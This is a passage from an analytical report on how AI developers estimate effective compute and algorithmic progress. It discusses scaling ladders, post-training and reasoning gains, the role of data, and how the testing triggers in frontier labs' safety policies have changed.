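| Both, plus FlashAttention | Independent | 3.48× | 1.80× |
| Multi-query attention | Dependent | 0.67× | 0.93× |
| Sparse attention | Dependent | 0.52× | 0.96× |

The last two rows move in the predicted direction, but both multipliers are still below 1, which means neither innovation beats the baseline. This conflicts with the losses. In the larger model, both innovations ended with a lower loss than the baseline, which should give a multiplier of at least 1 by the researchers' definition.

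The combined gain from the "independent" innovations fell by almost half when the model roughly doubled in size. If that decline continued, the gain would disappear after about one more doubling, which seems unlikely because developers still use these techniques in far larger models. The short training runs may have caused the drop, since a full-size version needs about 600,000 steps. The experiment tested only two sizes, too few to establish whether the gains depend on scale, so the labels are better treated as hypotheses.

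The gain from newer optimisers, the algorithms that adjust a model's parameters during training, may also depend on scale. *On the Optimizer Dependence of Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) discusses experiments in which their advantage over AdamW fell from about 1.4× at 100 million parameters to 1.1× at 1.2 billion. It warns that differences in how well researchers tune AdamW can shift the result by 0.2 to 0.3, which is about the size of the decline. *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (2025) reports that such gains hold up if researchers correctly adjust settings such as the learning rate as the model grows. An apparent change in the gain with scale may therefore be due to a change in how well researchers tuned the two optimisers.

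### Byrnes's estimate and the replies to it

Byrnes, who stresses having no experience training language models, uses these experiments to argue that, apart from the transformer and the Chinchilla correction, better learning algorithms have improved efficiency only about 10× since 2018, or roughly 30% a year. The estimate allows up to 3× for mixture-of-experts models, less than 1.5× for the other changes that Gundlach and colleagues tested, and another 2× for changes they did not test. It leaves out better data, post-training and methods for handling longer texts, which Byrnes considers important but hard to express as an efficiency gain.

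This is far below the 4× a year suggested by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, which would compound to 16,000× in seven years. Byrnes suspects that such figures include some gains twice. Suppose a company doubles its number of chips, and the extra communication between them cuts the share of peak speed it achieves from 60% to 40%. Its engineers then restore the share to 60%, so the company performs twice as many operations as before. If it also records the engineers' work as a 1.5× algorithmic gain, it will report a 3× rise in effective compute when the true rise is 2×. New chips that support faster but less precise arithmetic can lead to the same double counting, because the gain from adapting the training method to them can be recorded as both algorithmic progress and better hardware.

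Published figures suggest there is little real gain to find here. A reply to Byrnes's post lists utilisation rates, the share of peak speed achieved, for five large training systems from 2019 to 2025. The rates range from 30% to 55%, with no steady rise. A speed-up can also be valuable without changing the multiplier. In experiments by Sanderson and colleagues, FlashAttention, which reorganises calculations to suit the chip's memory, cut the larger model's training time from 484 to 320 minutes but left the multiplier at 1.

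According to the same reply, Gundlach and colleagues tested only six innovations, when the field has produced more than 40. The reply lists 15, mostly from recent DeepSeek and Kimi models. A co-author of the paper answered that the study covers innovations only up to mid-2023, and agreed that several of the later ones are important. So the experiments do not show that progress has been slow since then. But some of the gains claimed in the reply may be too high. Its figure for the optimiser Muon is about 2×, well above the 1.1× to 1.4× in the optimiser experiments.

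Mixture-of-experts models may be a larger omission. Forethought cites two studies of their advantage, one estimating 7× at 10^22 FLOP and the other 20× at 10^20 FLOP. Both find that the advantage grows with compute. Although the studies disagree on its size, either result would mean that the constant 2× Gundlach and colleagues include in their total is too low for large models.

Another possibility is that much of the unexplained gain comes from data. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* combined model designs from GPT-2 to OLMo-2 with datasets from 2019 to 2025. It offers the "naive interpretation" that most of the progress from 2019 to 2024 came from better data engineering. Epoch AI also considers data important, partly because scale-dependent algorithms would not explain why models improved over the preceding year without much growth in training compute.

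Epoch AI's main objection is that the experiments are too small. They stop at 10^18 FLOP, but the conclusions extend to 10^23, and the relationship between gain and scale might change over that range. This weakens both Byrnes's case and Gundlach and colleagues', because an innovation that looks minor in a 3.6-million-parameter model could be a major one at the frontier.

### Forecasting compute and algorithms together

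A developer setting a buffer usually forecasts the growth of its training compute and of its efficiency multiplier, then multiplies the two. When the gain from innovations depends on scale, the second forecast depends on the first. None of the rates from published models allows for this. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho and colleagues note that algorithmic progress might be faster at 10^25 FLOP than at 10^21, but they lack the data to test this, so they assume that it isn't.

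Suppose the multiplier has grown 2.8× a year while training compute grew 4× a year. If the gain is proportional to compute raised to the power 0.39, the 2.8× is the product of about 1.7× from scaling up and 1.6× from new methods. The table shows how effective compute would change over six months if the developer changed its spending.

| Growth of training compute per year | Effective compute after six months, forecasting separately | Effective compute after six months, forecasting together |
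|---|---|---|
| None | 1.7× | 1.3× |
| 4× | 3.3× | 3.3× |
| 16× | 6.7× | 8.8× |

The two forecasts agree only as long as compute keeps growing at its past rate. A developer that expects growth of 6.7× and sets a sevenfold buffer would pass the threshold before the next test if it accelerated its spending. The exponent of 0.39 comes from one pair of designs at tiny scale, so the last column illustrates the problem and is not a forecast.

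The buffer and the growth rate also have to be measured against the same baseline. Suppose a company only scales up its existing transformer, by 4× a year, and has a sixfold buffer measured in transformer compute. The buffer lasts 15.5 months. If the company multiplies its growth rate by the 1.7× a year that the same transformer gains relative to an LSTM, it will wrongly conclude that the buffer lasts only 11 months, because the growth rate is now measured against the LSTM while the buffer is still measured against the transformer. Converting both to LSTM compute gives 15.5 months again, because the sixfold buffer becomes twelvefold.

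It would also be risky to assume that algorithmic progress will nearly stop if compute stops growing. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme model in which this happens because better algorithms help only as long as there is enough compute to exploit them. But it suggests that researchers may have favoured methods that suit large training runs because compute was growing. With a fixed compute budget, they might look for methods that work better at the scale they have.

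It is also unclear how early a developer can spot a scale-dependent innovation. Josephson (2025) argues in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* that the largest gains take a lot of compute to find and validate. Tom Davidson, a researcher whom Josephson cites, replies that researchers may be able to extrapolate from smaller experiments. Josephson counters that what leading companies now call a small experiment may use hundreds of advanced chips.

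Scale-dependence also causes level error if a developer measures a new method in small models and applies the result to its largest one. Suppose a method's multiplier over the current recipe is 1.2 at 10^21 FLOP and 1.5 at 10^23. If the trend continues, it will be about 1.9 at 10^25. A developer that uses 1.5 for a model of that size will understate the model's effective compute by a factor of 1.25, and a buffer it believes is sixfold will be 4.8-fold. If the method behaves like the optimisers whose advantage fell from 1.4× to 1.1×, the developer will overstate effective compute instead. Testing at several sizes shows whether the multiplier is rising or falling, but the developer still has to guess how far the trend continues.

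## Counting gains from post-training, reasoning and better data

The estimates so far mostly describe pre-training, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. Much of what current models can do comes from later stages. In post-training, developers train the model further on worked examples, on people's ratings of its answers, or on problems with checkable answers. The last of these usually uses reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts each problem many times and training makes whatever led to correct answers more likely. These later stages can improve performance on one task as much as a tenfold increase in pre-training compute would, without improving it on another.

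### Why the public estimates mostly describe pre-training

The scaling-law fit by Ho and colleagues leaves out post-training. The estimates from benchmark scores and time horizons include some of it, because they use the scores of finished models. But Epoch AI warns in its newsletter that these estimates may also largely reflect pre-training, because companies publish little about the compute they use for post-training. The newsletter lists only one yearly rate for post-training, an informal figure of 3× from Anthropic.

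This gap has become more serious since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. According to Epoch AI, the best score on its capability index has since risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points for models without reasoning. Some of that difference probably reflects where companies put their best work, not reasoning training alone. *RL Environments and RL for Science*, from the industry newsletter SemiAnalysis, reports that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same pre-trained model, GPT-4o, and that post-training therefore drove 18 months of gains. GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which Epoch AI attributes to OpenAI's focus on scaling up post-training on a smaller model. A multiplier estimated from pre-training alone would miss nearly all of this progress.

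### The compute-equivalent gain

In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) express such improvements in units of compute. Their compute-equivalent gain is the efficiency multiplier of a single technique, measured against the same kind of model without it.

They ran no experiments of their own and relied on published comparisons, which often give only a lower bound. Toolformer, for example, is a small model that its developers trained to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It took about 1.5 × 10^22 FLOP and beat GPT-3, which took 3.1 × 10^23, on tests of facts, arithmetic and dates. The gain on those tests is therefore at least 20×. On translation it was nil, although the model had a translator to call on. Other techniques varied just as much:

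| Technique | Largest gain | Smallest gain | Extra training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toolformer | Over 20× (facts, arithmetic, dates) | None (translation) | 0.1% |
| Looking up similar text while writing | Over 43× (one Wikipedia test) | Almost none (two other tests) | Under 3.3% |
| Further training on cleaned scientific text | Over 67× (mathematics) | About 5× (science and engineering) | 10% |
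| InstructGPT (training on human examples and ratings) | Over 3,900× (following instructions) | None (many language tests) | 0.31% |

Epoch AI's newsletter summarizes the survey's gains as "usually 5× to 30×" for an individual technique. That range fairly describes the middle of the results, but it leaves out techniques that gave no gain and those that gave gains in the thousands. Davidson and colleagues caution that a 5× gain on one benchmark does not make a technique as useful overall as five times the compute, because extra pre-training tends to help with nearly everything. Since outsiders can often add such techniques cheaply after a model's release, they also suggested a safety buffer, with protections introduced before a model reaches a level known to be hazardous.

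### What early reasoning models were worth

In Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025), Ho and Berg applied the same idea to o1 and its successors. They fitted an S-shaped curve to the benchmark scores and pre-training compute of OpenAI's GPT models, then used it to estimate how much compute a GPT model would need to match a reasoning model's score. For o1, they divided this estimate by the compute of GPT-4o, which they took to be its starting point, and got about 9× on GPQA Diamond. They repeated this on the hardest level of MATH and on Mock AIME, and also compared Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The results ranged from 1× to 100×, with a central estimate of around 10×. The reasoning models had probably used less than 20% more training compute than the models they were compared with.

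The method works best in the middle of the curve. In an invented example, the logit of the score rises by 1.1 for each tenfold increase in compute, and the original model scores 50%. A reasoning model that scores 75% then has a 10× gain in effective compute. An error of three points in its score would change the estimate to 7× or 14×, which is tolerable. Near the top of the benchmark, a difference of two points triples the estimate, from 475× at a score of 95% to about 1,450× at 97%.

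This estimate also depends on guesses about which model came from which. Ho and Berg think o3 may well have started from GPT-4.1, whereas SemiAnalysis says GPT-4o. The newer GPT models on the curve also had better methods as well as more compute. The fit attributes the whole improvement to compute, so it probably understates the gain from reasoning.

A more basic difficulty is that reasoning models also think for longer when they answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet can run with extended thinking on or off, which makes it possible to roughly separate the effects of training and longer thinking. Ho and Berg found that the two contributed about equally. Because the two gains multiply, equal shares of a 10× gain are 3.2× each. The split is approximate, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote two to three times as many tokens as its predecessor even with extended thinking off. For a buffer, it is safer to test with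 as much thinking as a determined user could pay for, because a developer that tested with thinking off would record a 3.2× gain when users could get 10×.

Byrnes's *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists reasoning and reinforcement learning among changes that are "not really quantifiable as 'efficiency'". This description seems too strong for a test on which ordinary scaling also raises scores, but right for tasks the original model cannot do at all, such as running a chemistry experiment through lab equipment. Davidson and colleagues also decline to give a number in that case.

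### Counting the added compute

Suppose a developer pre-trains a model with 10^25 FLOP and then adds a reasoning stage that uses 10% as much compute. On one task, the finished model matches an ordinary model trained with 10^26 FLOP. On another, the reasoning stage makes no difference.

| | Task with a gain | Task without a gain |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training compute that would match it | 10^26 | 10^25 |
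| Multiplier, leaving out the added compute | 10 | 1 |
| Multiplier, counting the added compute | 9.1 | 0.91 |
| Effective compute, by either method | 10^26 | 10^25 |

Both methods give the same effective compute if the developer multiplies by the matching FLOP count, 10^25 in one case and 1.1 × 10^25 in the other. The 0.91 only means that the developer used 10% more compute and gained nothing from it on that task. Multiplying the 10 by the full 1.1 × 10^25 would wrongly mix the two methods.

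That mistake overstates effective compute by only 10% here, much less than the other errors, but the overstatement grows with the compute used for the reasoning stage. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, put reinforcement learning for DeepSeek's R1-Zero at 3.75% of its pre-training compute, and report that OpenAI used more than ten times as much reinforcement learning compute for o3 as for o1. If the 10% stage grew tenfold, it would use as much compute as pre-training, and mixing the two methods would overstate effective compute by a factor of 2.

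### Whether reinforcement learning has a multiplier

Once the reasoning stage is that large, its own methods matter too, and a developer might want a multiplier for them. Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours comparing recipes for reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. For a fixed model and dataset, they describe the pass rate R after compute C as:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀)/(1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

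R₀ is the starting pass rate, and A is the ceiling the recipe approaches with unlimited compute. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half the total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. If two recipes differ only in C_mid, the better one has a constant multiplier equal to the ratio of their C_mid values.

But recipes also differ in their ceilings. In one comparison, doing the arithmetic in the model's last layer at higher precision raised the ceiling, A, from 0.52 to 0.61. The table uses those two ceilings and, for illustration, assumes a starting pass rate of 0.20, B = 1 and the same C_mid for both recipes.

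| Compute used by the new recipe | Pass rate | Compute the old recipe would need | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × C_mid | 0.41 | 1.8 × C_mid | 1.8 |
| 2 × C_mid | 0.47 | 5.9 × C_mid | 2.9 |
| 3 × C_mid | 0.51 | 25 × C_mid | 8.2 |
| 4 × C_mid | 0.53 | No amount is enough | None |

The multiplier in the last row is also sensitive to small changes in the old ceiling. Repeated runs of one recipe gave ceilings that varied by about 0.02, and if the old ceiling were really 0.54, the multiplier would be about 7. The problem is milder once a recipe is good. When Khatri and colleagues removed single components from their best recipe, most removals slowed training without lowering the ceiling much, and a multiplier describes that kind of change well.

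Elo ratings, as used in chess, can remove the ceiling on scores. Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, trained agents for two video games and rated them by comparing pairs of agents on the same levels to see which scored higher. Raw game scores extrapolated poorly, while Elo rose steadily with the logarithm of compute. In the game Starpilot, it rose by 241 points for each tenfold increase in compute, so a lead of E points is equivalent to using 10^(E/241) times as much compute. However, their largest Starpilot run, with 100 times the compute of the biggest runs in the fit, fell 80 points short of the prediction, as if it had used 2.2 times less compute. Elo is also less useful for safety work because it ranks agents against one another and does not show when one of them can do something specific and dangerous.

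The return on reinforcement learning also depends on the pre-training before it. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, trained small models on chess games and then on chess puzzles. Models with more pre-training gained more from each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning. For a model with 20 million parameters, the best share of compute for reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 32% as the compute budget grew. A multiplier measured on one pre-trained model may therefore not apply to another.

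So a multiplier for reinforcement learning can be defined only for a given starting model, task and scoring method, and only for scores below the old recipe's ceiling.

### How much of the gain is data

Better data may matter more than any of these recipes. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (Millidge, 2025) compares Alibaba's Qwen3 with Meta's older Llama 2. Their designs are practically identical, yet Qwen3 performs far better. Millidge attributes the gap almost entirely to Qwen3's larger and more closely targeted training data. Llama 2 was trained mostly on loosely filtered web pages, and Qwen3 on huge numbers of synthetic mathematics, coding and multiple-choice questions. Llama 2 is probably still better at recalling obscure web content, such as old forum posts, which nobody tests.

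Millidge admits that this argument rests on experience in the field, not detailed evidence. Spending on data offers some support, though it reflects the gains companies expect rather than those they have achieved. Scale AI and Surge AI, which sell training data, each had revenue of about $1 billion, mostly from large AI companies as far as Millidge can tell. According to Epoch AI's newsletter, OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions on data, including reinforcement learning environments such as working copies of popular websites where a model can practise tasks.

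Millidge suggested a direct test in which old and new model designs are trained on old and new data, and *Pretraining progress is mostly data* reports an experiment of this kind. At 10^19 FLOP, switching from 2019 to 2025 data reduced the compute needed by 12×, and switching model recipes reduced it by 3.7×. As in the ablations by Gundlach and colleagues, the combined gain was smaller than the product of the separate gains. It was about 15× over the six years, or 1.57× a year, instead of 44×.

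The 12× figure comes from small models, and larger ones may benefit less from careful filtering because they have the capacity to learn from mediocre text too. The figure also depends on the test, a set of ten fairly easy benchmarks. Models trained on The Pile, a later dataset with many scientific papers, computer programs and legal opinions, scored worse on these benchmarks than models trained on the 2019 web pages, but the order might well be reversed on a coding test. Epoch AI is not convinced that data explains all of the measured progress, because some studies that tried to exclude distilled models and artificial data still found very fast gains.

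If Millidge is even partly right, the name "algorithmic progress" is quite misleading. A better algorithm, once published, is available to everyone and usually helps with many tasks, whereas data a company buys stays with the company and helps most with the tasks it covers. The multiplier for one skill can therefore jump because a developer bought training environments, even if nobody has had a new idea.

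### A separate multiplier for each dangerous capability

Reasoning helped on most of the benchmarks Ho and Berg examined, but made essentially no difference on about 10% of them. It barely helped with guessing where a photograph was taken or writing fiction, but helped enormously with competition mathematics. They tentatively suggest that this is because developers can train models more easily on tasks with checkable answers. If so, reasoning should improve a model's ability to break into computer systems, where an attempt clearly works or fails, more than its ability to give good advice on a laboratory procedure.

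Relying on that pattern without testing it would be unwise. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model and a Google Gemma model on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both got better at mathematics, but on many other tasks one improved while the other got worse. Forecasts from the first part of training held up well for mathematics when compute nearly doubled, but were much less reliable for coding and planning. A developer is unlikely to train a model directly on weapons design, so the model's dangerous capabilities will often be among the skills for which such forecasts are least reliable.

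The multiplier also depends on how many attempts the model gets. On mathematics, Cheng and colleagues often found that training raised the chance of success on the first try but lowered the share of problems the model solved at least once in 1,024 tries. The same training can therefore have a multiplier above 1 for someone who asks once and below 1 for someone who can try a thousand times and check each result. On a puzzle called BoxNet, the Qwen model improved on both measures, from 3.8% to 9.9% on the first try and from 34% to 51% within 1,024 tries.

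In the accounting example, suppose an ordinary model would reach the danger threshold for one skill at 6 × 10^25 FLOP. Before the reasoning stage, the developer has a sixfold buffer.

| Gain from the reasoning stage on that skill | Effective compute for that skill | Buffer left |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 × 10^25 | 6× |
| 3.2× | 3.2 × 10^25 | 1.9× |
| 10× | 10 × 10^25 | None; the model is 1.7× past the threshold |

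A developer that took the geometric mean of a 10× gain on one task and no gain (1×) on another would get 3.2× and believe it had a buffer of 1.9×. If the dangerous skill resembles the first task, the model has already crossed the threshold, and if it resembles the second, the developer will raise the alarm far too early. Testing more often would not help, because the error is in the estimated level of effective compute. The developer has to measure the gain on tests of the dangerous skill itself, although the curve is harder to fit because these tests are usually small and few older models have been run on them.

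## How developers measure effective compute internally

A company that trains frontier models can avoid many of the problems with estimates from public data because it knows how much compute each of its models took and can retrain an old recipe for comparison. In 2023 and 2024, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all included effective compute in their safety policies as a way to decide when to test a new model. They have published very little about how they measured it, so the procedure below is partly a reconstruction from Anthropic's definitions and from technical reports of similar comparisons, such as Beam's.

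### Training a ladder of small models

A scaling ladder is a series of models that a developer trains with the same recipe and increasing amounts of compute. The developer builds one ladder with the old recipe and another with the new one, fits a curve to each, and then calculates how much compute the old recipe would need to match the new one's loss. In the invented ladders below, the losses exclude irreducible loss, and the old recipe's loss is proportional to compute raised to the power −0.1.

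| Training compute (FLOP) | Loss, old recipe | Loss, new recipe | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^20 | 1.000 | 0.933 | 2.0 |
| 10^21 | 0.794 | 0.749 | 1.8 |
| 10^22 | 0.631 | 0.602 | 1.6 |
| 10^25 (extrapolated) | 0.316 | 0.312 | 1.1 |

Each multiplier is the ratio of the old loss to the new loss, raised to the power 10. A developer that averaged the three measured multipliers would use 1.8 for its large run and record 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP of effective compute. If it followed the downward trend instead, it would record about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP. The two results differ by a factor of 1.6, and the developer cannot tell from the small models alone which is right. The old and new losses at 10^25 FLOP differ by little more than 1%, and a 1% error in either would change the multiplier by about 10%.

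After the large run, the developer can compare the model's actual loss with the loss its new ladder predicted. This tests the new curve but not the old one, because nobody wants to use 10^25 FLOP to train a model with an outdated recipe. However, the developer's previous flagship is usually a large model trained with the old recipe. If that model took 3 × 10^24 FLOP, the developer has to extrapolate the old curve only about threefold beyond the data, instead of a thousandfold. A company can therefore measure this year's recipe against last year's fairly well. Comparisons over several years are less reliable because they multiply several such ratios together. If four ratios were each 1.2 times too high, their product would be about 2.1 times too high.

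### Compute multipliers, and why small-scale gains can vanish

Amodei described the results of this kind of work in a January 2025 essay, *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. He calls an innovation's efficiency multiplier its "compute multiplier". He wrote that frontier companies often find small multipliers of about 1.2×, sometimes medium ones of about 2×, and very occasionally one of about 10×. He guessed that their combined effect was around 4× a year.

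About eight small multipliers or two medium ones would produce 4× if the gains don't overlap. Ablations by Gundlach and colleagues show that this assumption can be badly wrong, so a developer should test the whole new recipe against the whole old one rather than multiply separate results.

A multiplier of 1.2 measured on small models may be much smaller on large ones. Some changes, perhaps including careful data filtering, give a small model something a large model would have learned anyway. Uneven tuning can also make a gain seem to shrink, as the optimiser experiments suggest.

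Selection can produce the same pattern even when an idea never helped. Suppose a company tests 100 useless ideas on small models, each with a true multiplier of 1 and a typical measurement error of 10%. The luckiest will appear to have a multiplier of about 1.27, which is better than Amodei's typical small one. When the company tries that idea in a larger run, the apparent gain disappears, and the company may conclude that the idea does not scale. A second test at the original size would have used less compute and shown that the idea never helped, because the lucky error would not recur.

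### Two meanings of effective compute

Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, defined effective compute as roughly the compute needed to train a model if there had been no improvements to pre-training or fine-tuning. Anthropic planned to track it through measures such as loss on a test set. By Version 2.2 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), a K-fold increase in effective compute instead meant an improvement in a pre-trained model's performance on relevant tasks "equivalent to scaling up the baseline model's training compute by a factor of K". The company planned to measure effective compute during pre-training on a weighted mix of datasets in areas such as coding and science. It called the method an open research question and warned that it might switch to another metric.

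Under the 2025 definition, the developer finds the new model's performance on the baseline's curve and reads off the corresponding compute. Many people instead multiply the new model's FLOP by a figure from the ladders. The two approaches agree if every model has the usual balance of parameters and data, but companies often train a smaller model on far more data than that balance suggests, because a small model is cheaper to run.

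In the next example the methods never change, so the multiplier is always 1. Suppose the second model performs as well as the first.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Effective compute, judged by performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 100 billion | 2 trillion | 1.2 × 10^24 | 1.2 × 10^24 |
| Second | 33 billion | 18 trillion | 3.6 × 10^24 | 1.2 × 10^24 |
| Third | 300 billion | 6 trillion | 10.8 × 10^24 | 10.8 × 10^24 |

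A developer that starts from FLOP counts two threefold increases. If it fully assesses the second model for some other reason, a rule that requires testing after a fourfold increase will not apply to the third. But the third model has nine times the effective compute of the second when judged by performance. The 2025 definition handles this case correctly, at least in principle.

### The triggers at 2×, 4× and 6×

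The three companies chose quite different multiples for their testing rules. OpenAI set its multiple in the December 2023 beta version of its *Preparedness Framework*.

| Policy | When the company would test |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | Every 4× in effective compute, and every three months |
| OpenAI, December 2023 | Whenever effective compute rose more than 2×, or after a major algorithmic breakthrough |
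| Google DeepMind, May 2024 | Every 6× in effective compute, and every three months of fine-tuning progress (as an aim) |
| Anthropic, October 2024 to February 2026 | After 4× in effective compute, or six months of fine-tuning and similar improvements |

These multiples set the interval between tests, not the buffer. In 2023, Anthropic made its 6× buffer larger than its 4× interval so that training could continue while evaluators worked. It also suggested that more dangerous models might need testing every 2×.

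A large training run could cross the gap between 4× and 6× before evaluators finished testing. Suppose a 90-day run will end with 16 times the effective compute of the last model the company assessed. If effective compute builds up evenly, the run passes 4× on day 23 and 6× on day 34, which leaves 11 days. Under its later policy, Anthropic hoped to finish testing and reach a decision within about a month. A partly trained model is also hard to test because it has not had the fine-tuning that brings out many of its abilities.

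The time limits were meant to catch improvements from post-training, whose size Anthropic could only guess. In a footnote, Anthropic estimated that training compute grew 4.2× a year from about 2018 to May 2024, algorithmic efficiency 2.8× and post-training 3×, though it called the post-training figure an "informal estimate". Multiplied together, these give about 35× a year. Anthropic used this rate to define "dramatic acceleration" in AI development as two years of such progress in one year, or roughly 1,000×.

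At those rates, training compute and pre-training efficiency together would take nearly seven months to grow 4×, so the six-month rule would usually have applied first. In six months they would have grown 3.4×, and post-training would have added another 1.7×, for a total of 5.9×. That would almost use up a sixfold buffer, but Anthropic had dropped the fixed buffer when it lengthened the interval to six months. The 2.8× is the estimate by Ho and colleagues, so the total is subject to the uncertainty in their fit as well as the guess about post-training.

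### Claude 3.5 Sonnet

A trigger based only on effective compute can miss a large gain in capability, as Anthropic's release of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 showed. The *Claude 3.5 Sonnet Model Card Addendum* reports that the model solved 64% of the problems on an internal coding test, compared with 38% for Claude 3 Opus, the company's previous best model. The test required a model to fix bugs or add features in open-source software, and hidden tests checked the result. Yet Claude 3.5 Sonnet had less than 4× the effective compute of Opus, so Anthropic's policy did not require the full evaluation.

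Anthropic did not publish the measured ratio, but the scores give some idea of how a model could be below the trigger overall and above it on coding. Suppose that Claude 3 Opus had an invented 4 times the effective compute of Claude 3 Sonnet, which is in the same family, and that the logit of each score rises in proportion to the logarithm of compute. The gap between the two models then gives a scale for measuring the next one.

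| Test | Claude 3 Sonnet | Claude 3 Opus | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Implied gain over Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 43.1% | 60.1% | 71.1% | 2.7× |
| GPQA Diamond | 40.4% | 50.4% | 59.4% | 3.5× |
| HumanEval (short programs) | 73.0% | 84.9% | 92.0% | 3.9× |
| Internal coding test | 21% | 38% | 64% | 5.9× |

The geometric mean of the last column is 3.8×, just below the trigger, but the gain on the internal coding test is well above the trigger. A different guess for the gap between the two older models would change all four numbers, but coding would still be the highest. The scores also reflect gains from post-training, which a measure based on pre-training loss would mostly miss. Either explanation could account for what happened, and both may have contributed.

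The coding test was relevant to safety because Anthropic used a similar one to judge whether the model could act autonomously, one of the dangers its policy covered. Some readers of the model card thought a fourfold trigger must be too large if it allowed such a jump. One suggested that Anthropic predict its results on dangerous-capability tests in advance and reconsider the trigger if a model beat the prediction by 10% or more. This rule seems sensible because it would expose errors in the conversion from effective compute to capability, which the trigger depends on but does not test.

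Anthropic tested the model anyway for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, cyberattacks and autonomy. The UK's AI Safety Institute tested a nearly final version, and METR took a first look at its autonomous abilities. The model scored higher than Opus in the risky areas but stayed below Anthropic's warning thresholds. The trigger's failure to fire did no harm, but only because Anthropic chose to do more than its policy required.

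### How level error affects a trigger

Even on a single well-chosen test, a developer only has an estimate of the ratio between two models. Suppose it measures a new model at 3× the effective compute of the last one it fully assessed, and its measurements have a typical error factor of 1.5. This means that about two-thirds of the time the true ratio lies between 3/1.5 and 3 × 1.5, or between 2× and 4.5×. If the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the distance from 3× to the 4× trigger is:

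ln(4/3) / ln(1.5) = 0.71 standard deviations

Given this measurement error, a developer that skips the full assessment because it measured 3× has about a 24% chance of having already passed 4×.

An error factor of 1.5 is plausible. Choosing between an average and a trend in the invented ladders changed the result by a factor of 1.6, and choosing when to end AlexNet's training changed its measured gain by a factor of nearly 1.5. The table shows the chance that the true ratio exceeds 4× for other error factors and measurements.

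| Measured ratio | Typical error factor 1.2 | Typical error factor 1.5 | Typical error factor 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | Under 0.1% | 4% | 16% |
| 2.5× | 0.5% | 12% | 25% |
| 3× | 6% | 24% | 34% |
| 3.5× | 23% | 37% | 42% |

A developer with an error factor of 1.5 would have to start the full assessment at a measured 2.05× to keep the chance of missing a true 4× at or below 5%. With an error factor of 1.2, it could wait until almost 3×, so a better measurement would avoid much testing. Training the same ladder again would reduce only random noise. If most of the error comes from extrapolating to large models, every repetition will contain the same error.

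Level error also affects the buffer in Anthropic's first policy. The 6× buffer is 1.5 times the 4× testing interval, and a factor of 1.5 is one standard deviation of the level error here. If the developer measured exactly 4×, there would be a 16% chance that the true ratio was already above 6×, not counting any training that continued during the tests.

Another rule in Anthropic's 2025 policy was even more exposed to this error because it had no margin. Once a model needed stronger protection against theft, Anthropic would not train a model of equal or greater capability until that protection was in place, and it defined "equal" as 1× in effective compute. With the same error factor of 1.5, a model measured at 0.8× would have a 29% chance of actually being at or above 1×.

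### What replaced the triggers

The companies have since moved away from fixed multiples. OpenAI dropped its 2× rule in April 2025. Its revised framework covers every frontier model it plans to release, internal agents that substantially advance the frontier, and smaller updates with unexpectedly large gains. Google's 2026 framework relies on its alert thresholds instead.

Anthropic made the change in February 2026, with Version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). It now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months that covers all its public models and some internal ones. Under Version 3.4, effective since July, it also publishes a separate analysis when it releases a model that is "significantly more capable" than those it has already analysed. If it concludes that an internal model poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research, it has 30 days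 to publish an analysis.

The phrase "significantly more capable" has no number attached. Without one, Claude 3.5 Sonnet would have been easier to count, since a jump on one important test could be enough. The company also has more discretion, and outsiders cannot point to a figure it has exceeded. In the June 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic (2026) instead compared the model with an existing, stronger one. Sonnet 5 scored below Claude Mythos 5 on every automated evaluation of AI research ability, so Anthropic concluded that it had not crossed that threshold. This comparison requires no multiplier or extrapolation, but it works only for models weaker than the company's best. For a new best model, the company still has to judge how large the improvement is.

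The threshold for automated AI research has changed similarly. The 2025 version gave a figure of roughly a 1,000× increase in effective compute over a year. Anthropic now asks whether overall capabilities are progressing twice as fast as it would expect without much help from AI, and twice as fast as the fastest rate it has seen over at least three generations of models. Effective compute appears only in an example explaining the doubling.

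### The internal data that METR saw

METR has had several chances to examine the evidence behind these statements. For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic gave METR the redacted and unredacted drafts and told it how much effective compute had increased between models. METR considered the compute information useful because Anthropic's argument depended partly on its new models being similar to earlier ones, which the public could not check. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR noted that Anthropic's February 2026 report still relied substantially on non-public evidence, including internal research tests and a staff survey.

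METR got much deeper access later in 2026, for a study of whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, it spent about 11 weeks on the company's data, from mid-August to late October. thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reproduces METR's summary of what it saw. Much of it is exactly what an outside estimate of effective compute lacks:

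| Internal data | What it could help to settle |
|---|---|
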